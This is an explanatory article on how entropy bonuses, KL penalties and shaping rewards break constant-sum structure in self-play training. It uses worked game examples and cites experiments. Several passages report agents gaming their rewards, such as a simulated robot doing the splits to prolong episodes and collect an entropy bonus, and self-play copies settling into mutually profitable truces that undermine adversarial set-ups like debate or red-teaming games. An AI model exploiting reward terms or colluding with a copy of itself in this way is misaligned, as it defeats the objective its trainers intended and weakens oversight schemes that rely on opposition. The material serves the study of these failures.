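# Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and shaping terms that break constant-sum structure in self-play

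## Self-play, constant-sum rewards and what training adds to them

Self-play trains a decision-making program by having it play a game against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts toward the actions that earned more. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) include both current copies and past versions as possible opponents, and report that self-play has found strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay close, and nobody has to collect human games first.

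Self-play trains a policy, which is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In practice, the policy is a neural network. A player's position in the game is a seat, and one network may fill every seat with the same parameters. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) did this for a two-player strategy game with hidden information in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. One network moved both armies, and every game supplied training data from both sides. The winner received +1 and the loser −1, and a game that reached 2,048 turns stopped with 0 for both. Trained with no other reward, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the game's public one-against-one ladder. The same scoring, with 0 for any draw, will serve as the running example.

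Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards that a seat collects over a game. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later rewards, so that R = Σₜ γᵗrₜ. In the running example every reward before the last is zero, and with γ = 1 the return is simply the result. The usual way to raise it is a policy gradient, a direction in which to move the network's parameters:

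∇J = E[ Σₜ R · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the seat took, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave it. Training plays some games, then makes each action more probable if the seat that took it ended with a positive return and less probable if the return was negative, in proportion to the return's size. After a decisive game, a shared network is therefore trained to make the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less probable. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline from R, which is the return one would have expected anyway. The difference is called the advantage, and using it makes an easy win count less than a surprising one.

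### Why the sum matters

A game is constant-sum when the players' payoffs add up to the same number whatever the players do, and zero-sum when that number is zero. In a general-sum game, the total depends on what the players do. The running example is zero-sum. Chess scoring, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, always totals 1, but subtracting ½ from each player's score makes it zero-sum without changing which move is better, so constant-sum and zero-sum games need no separate treatment.

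If two copies play a game whose payoffs have a fixed total, no joint change in their behaviour can benefit both, because any rise in seat 0's expected payoff lowers seat 1's by the same amount. For example, if they agree to draw every game, each averages 0, the same as if they fought and each won half the games. If each seat instead receives 0.2 for a draw and the other scores stay the same, the total is 0.4 after a draw and 0 otherwise, and agreeing to draw gains both copies 0.2 a game. They still have opposed interests in who wins, but they now share an interest in drawing.

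The textbook general-sum game is the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners serve 2 years each if both lie and 7 each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Their combined sentence ranges from 4 to 14 years. Both do better if they both lie than if they both confess, but each serves one year less by confessing, whatever the other does.

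Confessing is therefore each prisoner's best response, the policy that maximises one's own payoff against a given opponent. When every seat plays a best response to the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no seat can gain by changing its policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Plain self-play may not reach it, because paper is the best response to a rock-heavy policy and scissors is the best response to paper, so learners can keep cycling through the moves.

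In a two-seat constant-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, including opponents absent from training. If seat 0 plays its equilibrium policy and seat 1 deviates, seat 1 cannot gain, by the definition of equilibrium, so seat 0's payoff cannot fall, because the total is fixed. If the total can vary, the guarantee no longer holds, because seat 1's deviation may lower both seats' payoffs.

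Builders of game-playing agents rely on constant-sum rewards. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relies on them too. It has one model both write harmful prompts and defend against them, and it includes a theorem that the model's answers are safe at equilibrium. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a judge, also depends on constant-sum rewards, because a copy has reason to expose the other's false claim only if the other's loss is its own gain.

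### SPIRAL, a clean case

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game with bluffing) and Simple Negotiation, a resource-trading game. One model plays both seats, and a system prompt tells it which seat it holds. The seats take turns, and on each turn the model writes its reasoning and then a move, with the whole response counting as a single action. Every turn before the last earns zero reward. When the game ends, the rules give seat 0 a return R₀ of −1, 0 or 1, and seat 1 receives R₁ = −R₀.

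The trading game shows that a constant sum comes from the scoring, not the moves. The two players hold tokens for wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold and value them differently, so a trade can leave both with a better portfolio. But one player's reward is −1, 0 or 1 and the other's is the negative of that, so a trade that improves both portfolios doesn't change the total reward.

Some games favor one seat, as tic-tac-toe gives the first mover an edge. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each game and seat, a running average of that seat's past returns. If the first mover's average is 0.2, the second mover's is −0.2, and a win for the first mover yields advantages of 0.8 and −0.8, which still sum to zero. Without the separate baselines, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and scores on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

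With them, one model (Qwen3-4B-Base) rose from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks that contain no games. It is less clear how well those gains hold up. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the official SPIRAL code on the same base model and measured 45% on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 50% for the untrained model. The SPIRAL experiments had shown a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same benchmark. The reward design matters more here than the benchmark scores, and it is about as close to purely constant-sum as such training gets.

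### What engineers add, and why

Most training runs don't rely on a constant-sum reward alone, partly because a result at the end of a long game gives the network little to learn from. Straka and colleagues found that a randomly initialised network on a full-size map rarely won by chance, so they started the two sides 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages. A more common remedy is to add a term to the objective.

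The commonest addition in game-playing agents is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

With three actions and natural logarithms, a policy that plays each action a third of the time has entropy log 3, about 1.10. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.64, and always playing the same action gives 0. An entropy bonus rewards the policy with α·H, where H is its entropy and α is a small weight. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration and to stabilize self-play, where the opponent changes whenever the learner does. Straka and colleagues use it to keep the policy from settling too early on a narrow strategy.

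With language models the usual addition is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from those of a reference model, often the same network as it was before reinforcement learning:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

Suppose the policy again assigns probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the three actions, and the reference assigns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first action contributes 0.8 × log 1.6, or 0.376, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × log 0.4, or −0.092, so the KL divergence is 0.19. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If the reference is uniform, the divergence equals log 3 minus the policy's entropy, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward uniformly random play, up to a constant.

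It is impossible to sum over every text that a language model might write, so the penalty has to be estimated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that code usually does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token that the policy produced. A single estimate can be negative. In the example, before multiplying by β, the estimate is 0.47 when the policy samples the first action and −0.92 when it samples either of the others. These average out to the same 0.19.

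The textbook's reason for the KL penalty is that a policy may exploit errors in the learned reward model that scores its answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) also lists language drift and the forgetting of earlier skills. Drift is a concern in self-play because a reward based only on winning or losing gives no credit for readable sentences.

Intermediate rewards are given for progress before the result is known. In an early example, OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, simulated robots learned sumo wrestling with an initial reward adapted from one for teaching a humanoid to walk, plus a penalty for distance from the centre of the ring. The researchers then faded this reward to zero, so that only pushing the other robot out of the ring counted. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, kept hand-designed rewards of this kind, and its developers took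 steps against positive-sum situations that the two teams might otherwise have found. A curiosity bonus rewards reaching unfamiliar states, also to encourage exploration. A length penalty reduces the reward for long answers or long games, mostly to save computing time and keep text readable.

Some language-model self-play also rewards how the model plays. The red-teaming game of Liu and colleagues rewards each role for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Feng and colleagues start from SPIRAL's zero-sum games and use a second model to grade the reasoning. They multiply each seat's advantage by a score for how abstract the reasoning is, then add 0.2 times a second score, which ranges from −1 to 1, for how well the reasoning develops over the game.

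### Reward terms and loss terms

Engineers can add a term such as an entropy bonus to either the reward or the loss. A reward term counts toward the return, so earlier actions get credit for it and the policy can learn to steer toward states where the term is high. A loss term stays out of the return and only adjusts the policy's action probabilities at the states visited during the games. An entropy bonus in the loss therefore makes the policy more random at those states. In the reward, it also encourages the policy to reach states where acting randomly does little harm to its other rewards, and to stay there.

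Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, separated the effect of entropy in the return from its effect in the loss, using a small single-player task. An agent starts at one end of a chain of five nodes, receives a penalty of 0.05 for each step, and ends the episode by reaching the other end, so the best policy for the task is to walk straight there. The early, nearly random policy has an entropy of about 0.7, which at a weight of 0.2 adds 0.14 per step when entropy is part of the reward. Each extra step then gives a net reward of 0.09, which the agent loses by finishing. With the weight held fixed, the agent made almost no progress toward the far end. When Yu and colleagues removed the entropy from the return but kept it in the loss, with all other settings the same, the agent learned the task.

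Some methods put the KL penalty in the reward, and others put it in the loss. The standard form, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracts it from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, now a common algorithm for training reasoning models, which puts the penalty in the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. Both placements occur in self-play. The red-teaming game includes the penalty in the return, so each token's return reflects the divergence of all the tokens after it, while the Generals.io agent has its entropy bonus in the loss. SPIRAL has separate coefficients for a KL term in the loss and a KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues set both to zero.

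F₀ and F₁ denote whatever training adds to the two seats' payoffs. In the running example the outcome rewards sum to zero, so the total is F₀ + F₁, which the rules of the game don't hold constant. This total might vary even if neither copy can affect the other's share, or it might rise when the two play in a way that benefits both, as with the 0.2 for a draw.

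## How to tell whether an added term changes the game

To test an added term, first write out everything that training maximises for each seat:

U₀ = u₀ + b₀

U₁ = u₁ + b₁

Here uᵢ is the outcome reward that seat i can expect when policies π₀ and π₁ meet, and bᵢ is the expected size of the added term. If a seat receives several added terms, Fᵢ is their sum, and it is easier to test them one at a time. The two payoffs add up to

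U₀ + U₁ = c + b₀ + b₁

where c is the fixed total of the outcome rewards, zero in the running example. Whether the total varies therefore depends on the added terms alone.

If b₀ + b₁ is constant, the game is still constant-sum, and the copies cannot increase their total reward by cooperating. The sum is constant if each seat gets a fixed bonus per game, or if any reward one seat gets for capturing a piece is subtracted from the other's reward. The copies may still learn to play differently, because a large enough reward for captures makes a capture worth more than a win.

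If the sum varies, the next step is to check what each term depends on. An own-policy term depends only on the policy of the seat that receives it. A coupled term also depends on what the other seat does. The 0.2 for a draw is coupled, since no seat can draw alone. If both terms are own-policy terms, the game has the same equilibria as some constant-sum game. If either term is coupled, the game may not have the same equilibria as any constant-sum game, and the coupled term needs further analysis.

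### Why own-policy terms keep the equilibria of a constant-sum game

Suppose b₀ depends only on π₀, and b₁ only on π₁. Now subtract each seat's added term from the other seat's payoff:

W₀ = U₀ − b₁(π₁)

W₁ = U₁ − b₀(π₀)

When seat 0 looks for a best response, π₁ doesn't move, so b₁(π₁) is just a number. Subtracting it lowers all of seat 0's options by the same amount and leaves the best one where it was. The same holds for seat 1. The two games therefore have the same best responses, and so the same equilibria. But the new payoffs have a fixed total:

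W₀ + W₁ = (u₀ + b₀ − b₁) + (u₁ + b₁ − b₀) = c

So the original game has the same equilibria as a constant-sum game, even though its total reward varies. Some training methods apply this cross-subtraction to the actual rewards, but the proof uses it only as a mathematical step.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call such games zero-sum equivalent. One of their examples is a contest for a prize. Each player's chance of winning depends on everyone's effort, but only the player's own effort is subtracted from its payoff, so the total payoff is the prize minus everyone's effort. An entropy bonus in a one-move game has the same form. The outcome reward corresponds to the prize, and the bonus a player gives up by being predictable corresponds to its effort.

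The two terms can differ in size and kind, but the proof requires each bᵢ to depend only on seat i's own policy. In a game of many moves, the entropy a seat collects also depends on which positions arise, and the opponent's moves influence that.

### A matrix game with an entropy bonus

In a matrix game the two seats move once, at the same time, and a table gives the result. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, analyse the zero-sum version with an entropy bonus. The row seat chooses a probability distribution x over its actions, the column seat chooses y, and the row seat's payoff is

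x′Ay + tH(x) − tH(y)

Here A is the table of the row seat's outcome rewards, x′Ay is the average reward under the two distributions, H is entropy and t is the weight of the bonus. The column seat gets the negative of all this. The last term subtracts the column seat's weighted entropy from the row seat's reward. Training code normally leaves out the opponent's entropy, giving the row seat x′Ay + tH(x) and the column seat −x′Ay + tH(y). By the argument above, the two versions have the same equilibria.

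For any t above zero, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(expected reward / t). Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium and use it to model players who see their payoffs imperfectly.

Take the following rewards for the row seat:

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 2 | −1 |
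| Row plays second action | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the row seat plays its first action, and q the probability that the column seat plays its first. The row seat's first action earns 3q − 1 on average and its second earns 1 − 2q, so the first is better by 5q − 2. Without a bonus, the row seat mixes the two only if they earn the same, which requires q = 0.4. The same calculation for the column seat gives p = 0.4. At this Nash equilibrium, the row seat wins 0.2 per game on average.

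With the bonus, the equilibrium has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5q − 2)/t))

q = 1 / (1 + exp((5p − 2)/t))

For t = 1 the solution is p ≈ 0.489 and q ≈ 0.391. The bonus pulls the row seat toward an even split. It pulls the column seat the same way, but the row seat now plays its first action so often that answering with the first column lowers the column seat's payoff, and q falls slightly. With t = 0.1 the equilibrium stays nearer the original, at p ≈ 0.409 and q ≈ 0.393.

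At t = 1 the two entropies are 0.693 and 0.669, so the bonuses total 1.362. They would total 1.346 at the old equilibrium and 1.386 if both seats played evenly. The sum varies, but each seat's entropy depends only on its own strategy, so neither seat can raise the other's bonus.

The shift makes the row player easier to exploit once the bonus is no longer counted. A column player who knows that the row player uses p = 0.489 can hold the row player's average payoff to 0.023 instead of 0.2. This loss of about 0.177 is the row player's exploitability, meaning how much a best-responding opponent could gain compared with equilibrium play. The column player's exploitability is 0.018. Cen and colleagues show that the sum of the two exploitabilities stays below a chosen limit ε if t is set to ε/4 divided by log m + log n, where m and n are the numbers of actions. For this game and a limit of 0.1,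 that gives t ≈ 0.018. The rule is conservative because it has to hold for every payoff table. In this game, even t = 0.1 gives a combined exploitability of only 0.032.

The advantage of a larger t is faster and steadier learning. In one of the paper's two methods, each player first predicts the other's next policy and then responds to the prediction. The distance to the equilibrium, measured as a KL divergence, is guaranteed to shrink by at least a fraction ηt per step, where η is the learning rate. With the largest learning rate the theorem allows for the table above, the guaranteed reduction is 20% per step at t = 1 and about 2.4% at t = 0.1.

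The proof doesn't use any property specific to entropy. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use the same form to pick AI agents for a task. Two players each choose a probability distribution over the agents and try to be the one human voters prefer. The added term is a penalty that combines each agent's running cost with the sum of squared probabilities. Each player's own penalty is subtracted from its payoff and the other player's is added, so the game is zero-sum.

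### Equal equilibria do not rule out joint gains

It is tempting to conclude that own-policy terms can't give the copies a common interest. That is too strong, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why. In the version with sentences of 1, 2, 7 and 8 years, let dᵢ be 1 if prisoner i confesses and 0 otherwise. Counting years in prison as negative, prisoner i's payoff is

−2 + dᵢ − 6dⱼ = (6dᵢ − 6dⱼ) + (−2 − 5dᵢ)

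The first bracket is a zero-sum game in which confessing moves 6 from the other prisoner's payoff to the confessor's. The second is an own-policy term that subtracts 5 from a prisoner's own payoff for confessing and adds a constant. The prisoner's dilemma, the textbook example of a shared interest, is therefore a zero-sum game with own-policy terms added, and Hwang and Rey-Bellet list it among the zero-sum equivalent games. Its only equilibrium is for both prisoners to confess, as in the zero-sum game, although in the dilemma both would do better if both lied.

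The entropy example contains a similar but much smaller gain. At equilibrium with t = 1, the row seat's payoff including its bonus is 0.8889 and the column seat's is 0.4732. If they moved together to p = 0.52 and q = 0.397, they would get 0.8905 and 0.4736. Neither has a reason to move alone, because each starts from its own best point and moving would lower its own payoff very slightly. Both gain by moving together because each seat's move helps the other more than it hurts itself.

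With own-policy terms, the copies may therefore still be able to do better together. The proof shows that a player maximizing only its own payoff has no incentive to move toward such an outcome. Whether training can find the joint gain depends on which effects the gradient update includes.

### How coupled terms create shared gains

A coupled term can reward both seats for reaching the same state. In the running example, each seat receives 0.2 after a draw. Suppose each seat either attacks or plays for a draw. If both attack, each wins half the time. If only one attacks, it wins with probability w and loses otherwise, so its expected reward is 2w − 1.

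Against an opponent who plays for a draw, doing the same yields 0.2 and attacking yields 2w − 1, so peaceful play is an equilibrium as long as w is at most 0.6. Without the bonus, it is not an equilibrium if a lone attacker wins more often than it loses. When w = 0.55, copies that already play for a draw more than half the time each do better by doing so more often, and they settle on drawing every game. If they start below half, they settle on attacking. When w = 0.65, attacking is always better, and the game becomes another prisoner's dilemma. The effect of a bonus therefore depends on its size relative to what a player can win by attacking an opponent who plays for a draw.

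The other route is influence, where one seat's actions change the other's bonus. Suppose rock-paper-scissors scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and each seat gets an extra 1 whenever its opponent plays rock. A seat can't affect its own bonus, so its best responses don't change, and the equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time, which gives each seat an average of ⅓. If both always played rock, each would get 1, but either could then get 2 by switching to paper.

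Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, study payments of this kind, which depend only on the opponent's action. The payments preserve best responses and equilibria, but they can change the equilibrium payoffs and the payoff a player can guarantee itself. They can also reverse which outcome both players prefer. If both players mix their actions at equilibrium and at least one of them has three or more actions, some choice of payments makes a fixed pair of actions better than the equilibrium for both players, by any desired margin, while leaving the equilibria unchanged.

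For a one-move game there is a quick check on whether the equilibria are still those of a constant-sum game. Let S(a, b) be the two seats' total payoff when seat 0 plays a and seat 1 plays b. For every pair of actions a and a′ for seat 0, and b and b′ for seat 1, compute

S(a, b) − S(a, b′) − S(a′, b) + S(a′, b′)

If the result is always zero, the total splits into one part that depends on seat 0's action and another that depends on seat 1's. Subtracting each part from the opposite seat's payoff then gives a constant-sum game with the same best responses. If the result is ever nonzero, no subtraction of this kind works. The result is −4 + 9 + 9 − 14 = 0 for the prisoner's dilemma. It is 0.4 for the draw bonus, whatever the value of w. When a term depends on whole distributions, as entropy does, the same check applies with policies in place of actions.

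Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove a general version, in which any game splits in exactly one way into a zero-sum equivalent game and a remainder that gives all players identical payoffs. For two players, the check is nonzero exactly when that remainder is present. A nonzero result is a reason to look further, because the old equilibria may no longer hold. Even when the result is zero, there can be gains that players would pursue only if trained jointly, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

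### One network in both seats

Ordinary self-play doesn't automatically train a network to act in the common interest, even when the same network fills both seats. An update that improves seat 0's play also changes seat 1's, but the gradient for seat 0 leaves out the effect of that change because it treats seat 1's policy as fixed.

Call the parameters θ₀ in seat 0 and θ₁ in seat 1, differentiate, and only then set them equal. If each seat's payoff counts only for that seat's own actions, the update is

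per-seat gradient = ∂U₀/∂θ₀ + ∂U₁/∂θ₁

The gradient of the total payoff has two more terms:

gradient of the total = per-seat gradient + ∂U₁/∂θ₀ + ∂U₀/∂θ₁

These cross terms measure how each seat's actions affect the other seat's payoff. The usual policy gradient omits them because it doesn't use seat 0's return to update the probabilities of seat 1's actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the per-seat gradient and the gradient of the total payoff point in opposite directions, even for the same network playing the same games. One network plays both seats and confesses with the same adjustable probability in each. A seat's own confession adds 1 to its payoff, so the per-seat gradient is 1 + 1 = 2, and following it makes confessing more likely. Each confession also reduces the other prisoner's payoff by 6, so the cross terms sum to −12. The gradient of the total is therefore 2 − 12 = −10, and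 following it makes lying more likely.

If the outcome rewards have a constant sum, the cross terms exactly cancel the outcome's part of the per-seat gradient, so the gradient of the total contains only the added terms. In the entropy example, following that gradient would lead both seats to choose evenly between their actions, whatever the payoffs in the table. An own-policy term's cross terms are zero, so it gives the network the same push under either gradient, but under the per-seat gradient the outcome still pushes against it.

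Because the seats share parameters, what the network learns in seat 0 may carry over to seat 1, and the copies might arrive at a cooperative pattern by accident. But the gradient for each seat doesn't include the benefit to the other seat, so training won't reinforce a cooperative action unless it also increases the acting seat's own return.

Both seats can gain from a state that raises each one's payoff, such as a draw with a bonus, and the per-seat gradient can find such a state without any cross terms. When a seat's action raises only the other seat's bonus, the per-seat gradient doesn't reinforce that action unless the other seat can reciprocate later in the same game.

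### Training set-ups that include the cross terms

Some designs credit each seat for the other's payoff. The simplest pools the rewards and gives both seats U₀ + U₁. Another trains one policy to choose an action for each seat and maximise a single return, as researchers have done with curiosity-driven agents on the video game Pong. This second design has only one decision-maker, so there is no distinction between own and other payoffs.

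Differentiating through the opponent has part of the same effect. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) aims to produce agents that cooperate in general-sum games without being exploited. It trains an agent against a second network, the detective, which observes the agent's behaviour and approximates the best response to it. The agent's gradient then accounts for how changing its own policy would change the detective's actions. LOLA, an earlier method, similarly accounts for the opponent's next learning step. In both methods, the agent still maximises only its own return, but it gets credit for influencing the opponent to act in ways that increase that return.

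Aghajohari and colleagues also add a self-play term, in which the agent plays a copy of itself and the update is

E[ R₀ · Σₜ ( ∇ log π(a₀,ₜ) + ∇ log π(a₁,ₜ) ) ]

where a₀,ₜ and a₁,ₜ are the two seats' actions at step t. Seat 0's return now adjusts the actions of both seats. In a symmetric game, where the seats have the same options and rewards, two identical copies expect the same return. The update is therefore proportional to the gradient of R₀ + R₁, as their appendix proves. Pooling has come in although no line of the code adds the rewards together. If the game is also zero-sum, R₀ + R₁ is always zero and so is the expected update.

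They tested the method on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a small grid and can hurt each other by taking the other's coins. Agents trained with the self-play term scored 0.33 when playing themselves, against 0.34 for a pair that always cooperates. Agents trained without it didn't cooperate with themselves. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of agent learned to copy the opponent's last move, but those trained without the term opened by defecting. These runs compare the pooled update with no self-play, so they don't isolate the cross terms. The missing comparison comes from earlier work that the paper cites, in which two ordinary learners, each trained on its own return, ended up always defecting.

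A programmer could easily write this pooled update by accident. Suppose a training pipeline stores a two-sided conversation between copies of a language model as one sequence and multiplies every token's gradient by a single seat's return. If the seats have different roles, the model learns to help that seat win whichever role it is playing. If the roles are symmetric and the rewards zero-sum, the model learns nothing on average, which someone would probably notice. An added term makes the loss of the outcome signal harder to see, because the model still improves at collecting that term.

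### Where the common terms fall

The same term can belong to different classes depending on the game and on where the code puts it. For a loss term, the class describes how the term's size varies. Its training signal is weaker than the class implies, because a loss term gives no credit to earlier actions. The table applies when the outcome rewards have a constant sum and each seat learns from its own return.

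| Added term | Class | What the other seat can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment to each seat for every game | Constant total | Nothing |
| Reward to one seat with an equal charge to the other | Constant total | Change its size, but one seat's gain is the other's loss |
| Entropy bonus in a one-move game | Own-policy | Nothing |
| KL penalty toward a fixed reference model in a one-move game | Own-policy | Nothing |
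| Entropy bonus or KL penalty in the return, over many moves | Coupled | Steer the game toward states where the bonus is high or the penalty low |
| Entropy bonus or KL penalty in the loss, over many moves | Coupled | Affect which states arise, without credit for doing so |
| Reward for using the required format | Own-policy, if the seat can meet the format in every situation | Nothing, or make the format harder to keep |
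| Length penalty on a seat's own answers | Coupled, unless the length is independent of the other's messages | Write messages that need only short answers |
| Charge to both seats for each turn | Coupled | Help to end the game early, which pays both |
| Bonus to both seats for a draw | Coupled | Agree to the draw or refuse it |
| Curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states | Coupled | Help to reach new states, which can pay both |
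| Intermediate reward for progress, with no charge to the other seat | Usually coupled | Allow progress or prevent it, and possibly trade it |

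## Entropy bonuses

In a one-move game, an entropy bonus depends only on the policy of the seat that receives it, so the game keeps the equilibria of a constant-sum game. Over many moves this no longer holds. If training puts the bonus in the return, a seat receives a payment at every position where it moves, and its expected total is

bᵢ = α Σₛ d(s) H(πᵢ(· | s))

Here α is the weight of the bonus, the sum covers the positions where seat i moves, and d(s) is the average number of times a game reaches position s, with later visits counting for less if the discount factor is below 1. The entropy at each position depends only on seat i's policy, but d(s) depends on both policies because both seats' moves affect which positions arise.

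The other seat can therefore change the bonus by prolonging the game or cutting it short, since the values of d(s) add up to the number of moves seat i makes. It can also steer toward positions where seat i loses little by moving at random. Weighting each position's entropy only by seat i's own contribution to the probability of reaching it would remove this influence, but ordinary training code counts every position that comes up.

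When a seat's choice of move matters, its best policy has little randomness. A policy that maximises return, including the bonus, gives each move a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected return after that move. With α = 0.01, a move worth 0.05 less than the best one is exp(−5), or about 0.007, times as likely to be played. The seat therefore gets a large bonus only where several moves differ in value by about 0.01 or less. The bonus is close to zero when one move wins and the rest lose. It is close to its maximum when little depends on the next move, which is often true for both seats.

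### An endgame in which both seats prefer to play on

Suppose that seat 0 stands better in the running example. It can end the game now by a line that wins three times in four, for an expected +0.5, which leaves seat 1 with −0.5. Or it can play on from an even position in which neither side can make progress, and the game ends in a draw after 50 more moves by each seat. Each of those moves is a choice among 4 actions. The entropy bonus is in the return with a weight of 0.01, and γ = 1. Since no move in the even position affects the result, each seat plays uniformly at random and collects

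0.01 × ln 4 × 50 = 0.693

Leaving aside the small bonus for the first choice itself, the payoffs are:

| Seat 0's choice | Seat 0 | Seat 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the game now | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Play on | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

Playing on raises both seats' returns. Seat 0 gains 0.193 even though it gives up its advantage, and seat 1 gains 1.193. Without the entropy bonus, playing on would be worth 0 to seat 0, so seat 0 would end the game. The per-seat gradient is enough to find this shared gain because seat 0's own return increases.

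Seat 0 benefits from playing on only if its entropy averages more than 1 per move. Splitting its moves evenly among three of the four actions would give it a total bonus of 0.549, which is enough, but splitting them between two would give only 0.347. If rewards are discounted by γ = 0.99 for each of a seat's moves, the 50 bonuses are worth about 0.54, and with γ = 0.95 only about 0.24.

Seat 0 makes the choice, but seat 1 can affect it. Suppose seat 1 can keep the position sharp, so that both seats must choose carefully and their entropy averages only 0.2 per move. Playing on then gives each seat 0.1, so seat 0 prefers to end the game, which leaves seat 1 with −0.5. Seat 1 does better by keeping the position quiet. The four-term check on the total payoff gives 0 − 0 − 1.386 + 0.2 = −1.186, which isn't zero, so the bonus is a coupled term.

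The example depends on the even position being dead, meaning that neither seat can win it, so neither has a reason to attack. If a seat could attack a randomly moving opponent and win 80% of the time, attacking would be worth 0.6. That is less than the 0.693 for playing on at the start, but with 40 moves left playing on is worth only 0.555, so attacking is better. A seat that expects an attack on the next move has reason to attack first, and the same argument applies to each earlier move, back to the beginning. Perfectly far-sighted players would therefore never start the truce, though networks that learn by small gradient steps may not learn to attack that early.

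### The same bonus as a loss term

With entropy in the loss, the update is

E[ Σₜ ( R · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

and R contains only the outcome reward. In the endgame, ending the game now has an expected return of 0.5 and playing on has an expected return of 0. The entropy term does pull seat 0 toward splitting its probability evenly between the two options, but only at that one position. It gives no credit for the 50 payments that would follow.

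With the same weight, the two placements of the entropy term lead seat 0 to nearly opposite behavior. If the entropy is in the loss, the two forces balance when seat 0 plays on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.5/0.01)), about 2 × 10⁻²². If it is in the return, playing on is better by 0.193, and seat 0 ends the game with probability about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

An entropy bonus in the loss changes how the seats play. Both make more random moves, so a seat may learn to avoid positions where its own errors would badly hurt its result. The returns it learns from still contain only the result of the game, and they sum to zero across the seats.

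### Evidence from single-player tasks

The clearest experiments on this difference have only one agent. Yu and colleagues, whose five-node chain shows an agent declining to finish, call the loss term an entropy cost and the reward term an entropy reward. They studied both in soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control and other tasks with continuous actions. SAC trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return Q that follows an action. The critic's training target is

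r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) + α H(π(· | s′)) ]

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the next action. The policy then shifts toward actions that maximise Q + αH. Entropy therefore enters SAC twice, as a reward term in the critic's target and as a loss term in the policy update. Yu and colleagues made a variant, SACLite, by deleting it from the target only. A second variant, SACZero, keeps it there but subtracts a running average, so that the bonus averages zero.

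This problem is called reward inflation, because every step up to the end of an episode earns a bonus and nothing after it does. SACLite and SACZero both learned the five-node chain. SAC normally adjusts the weight on the entropy bonus during training to hold the entropy near a target. With that adjustment, SAC eventually reached the end of the chain every time, but it took longer, and its predicted returns rose far too high before they came down.

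In another task, a simulated two-legged robot receives a reward of up to 300 for walking to the end of a course and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the episode. After about 1 million steps of SAC training, most episodes ran to their limit of 1,600 steps, and Yu and colleagues found the robot doing the splits on the ground without moving forward. This kept the episode going, so the robot continued to collect the entropy bonus. The bonus shrank at about 1.2 million steps, when the automatic adjustment cut its weight, but SAC was still struggling to improve at 2 million. SACLite and SACZero quickly got past the behaviour.

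Removing the end of the episode should remove the inflation, and on an endless version of the chain all three methods did equally well. But SAC did much worse than SACLite on two of four robot-arm tasks that have no natural end. Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons: the average bonus keeps changing as the weight changes, which makes the critic's target unstable, and the bonus may draw the policy toward states irrelevant to the task. The second reason would explain why SACZero also did worse than SACLite on some tasks.

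The harm appeared on only some tasks. On four standard locomotion tasks, the three methods scored about the same. SACLite was much better on three of eight tasks from another collection and nearly equal on the other five. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on six Atari games, where putting entropy in the return worked as well as putting it in the loss, or possibly better. They recommend SACLite, or SACZero when an entropy reward is necessary.

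### What changes with a second seat

In a single-player task, stalling hurts only the agent that stalls. In a zero-sum game, the other seat gains whatever one seat loses by stalling, so the opponent can be expected to punish it if only one seat collects the bonus. But in the endgame both seats collect it, and seat 1 has even more reason than seat 0 to keep the game going.

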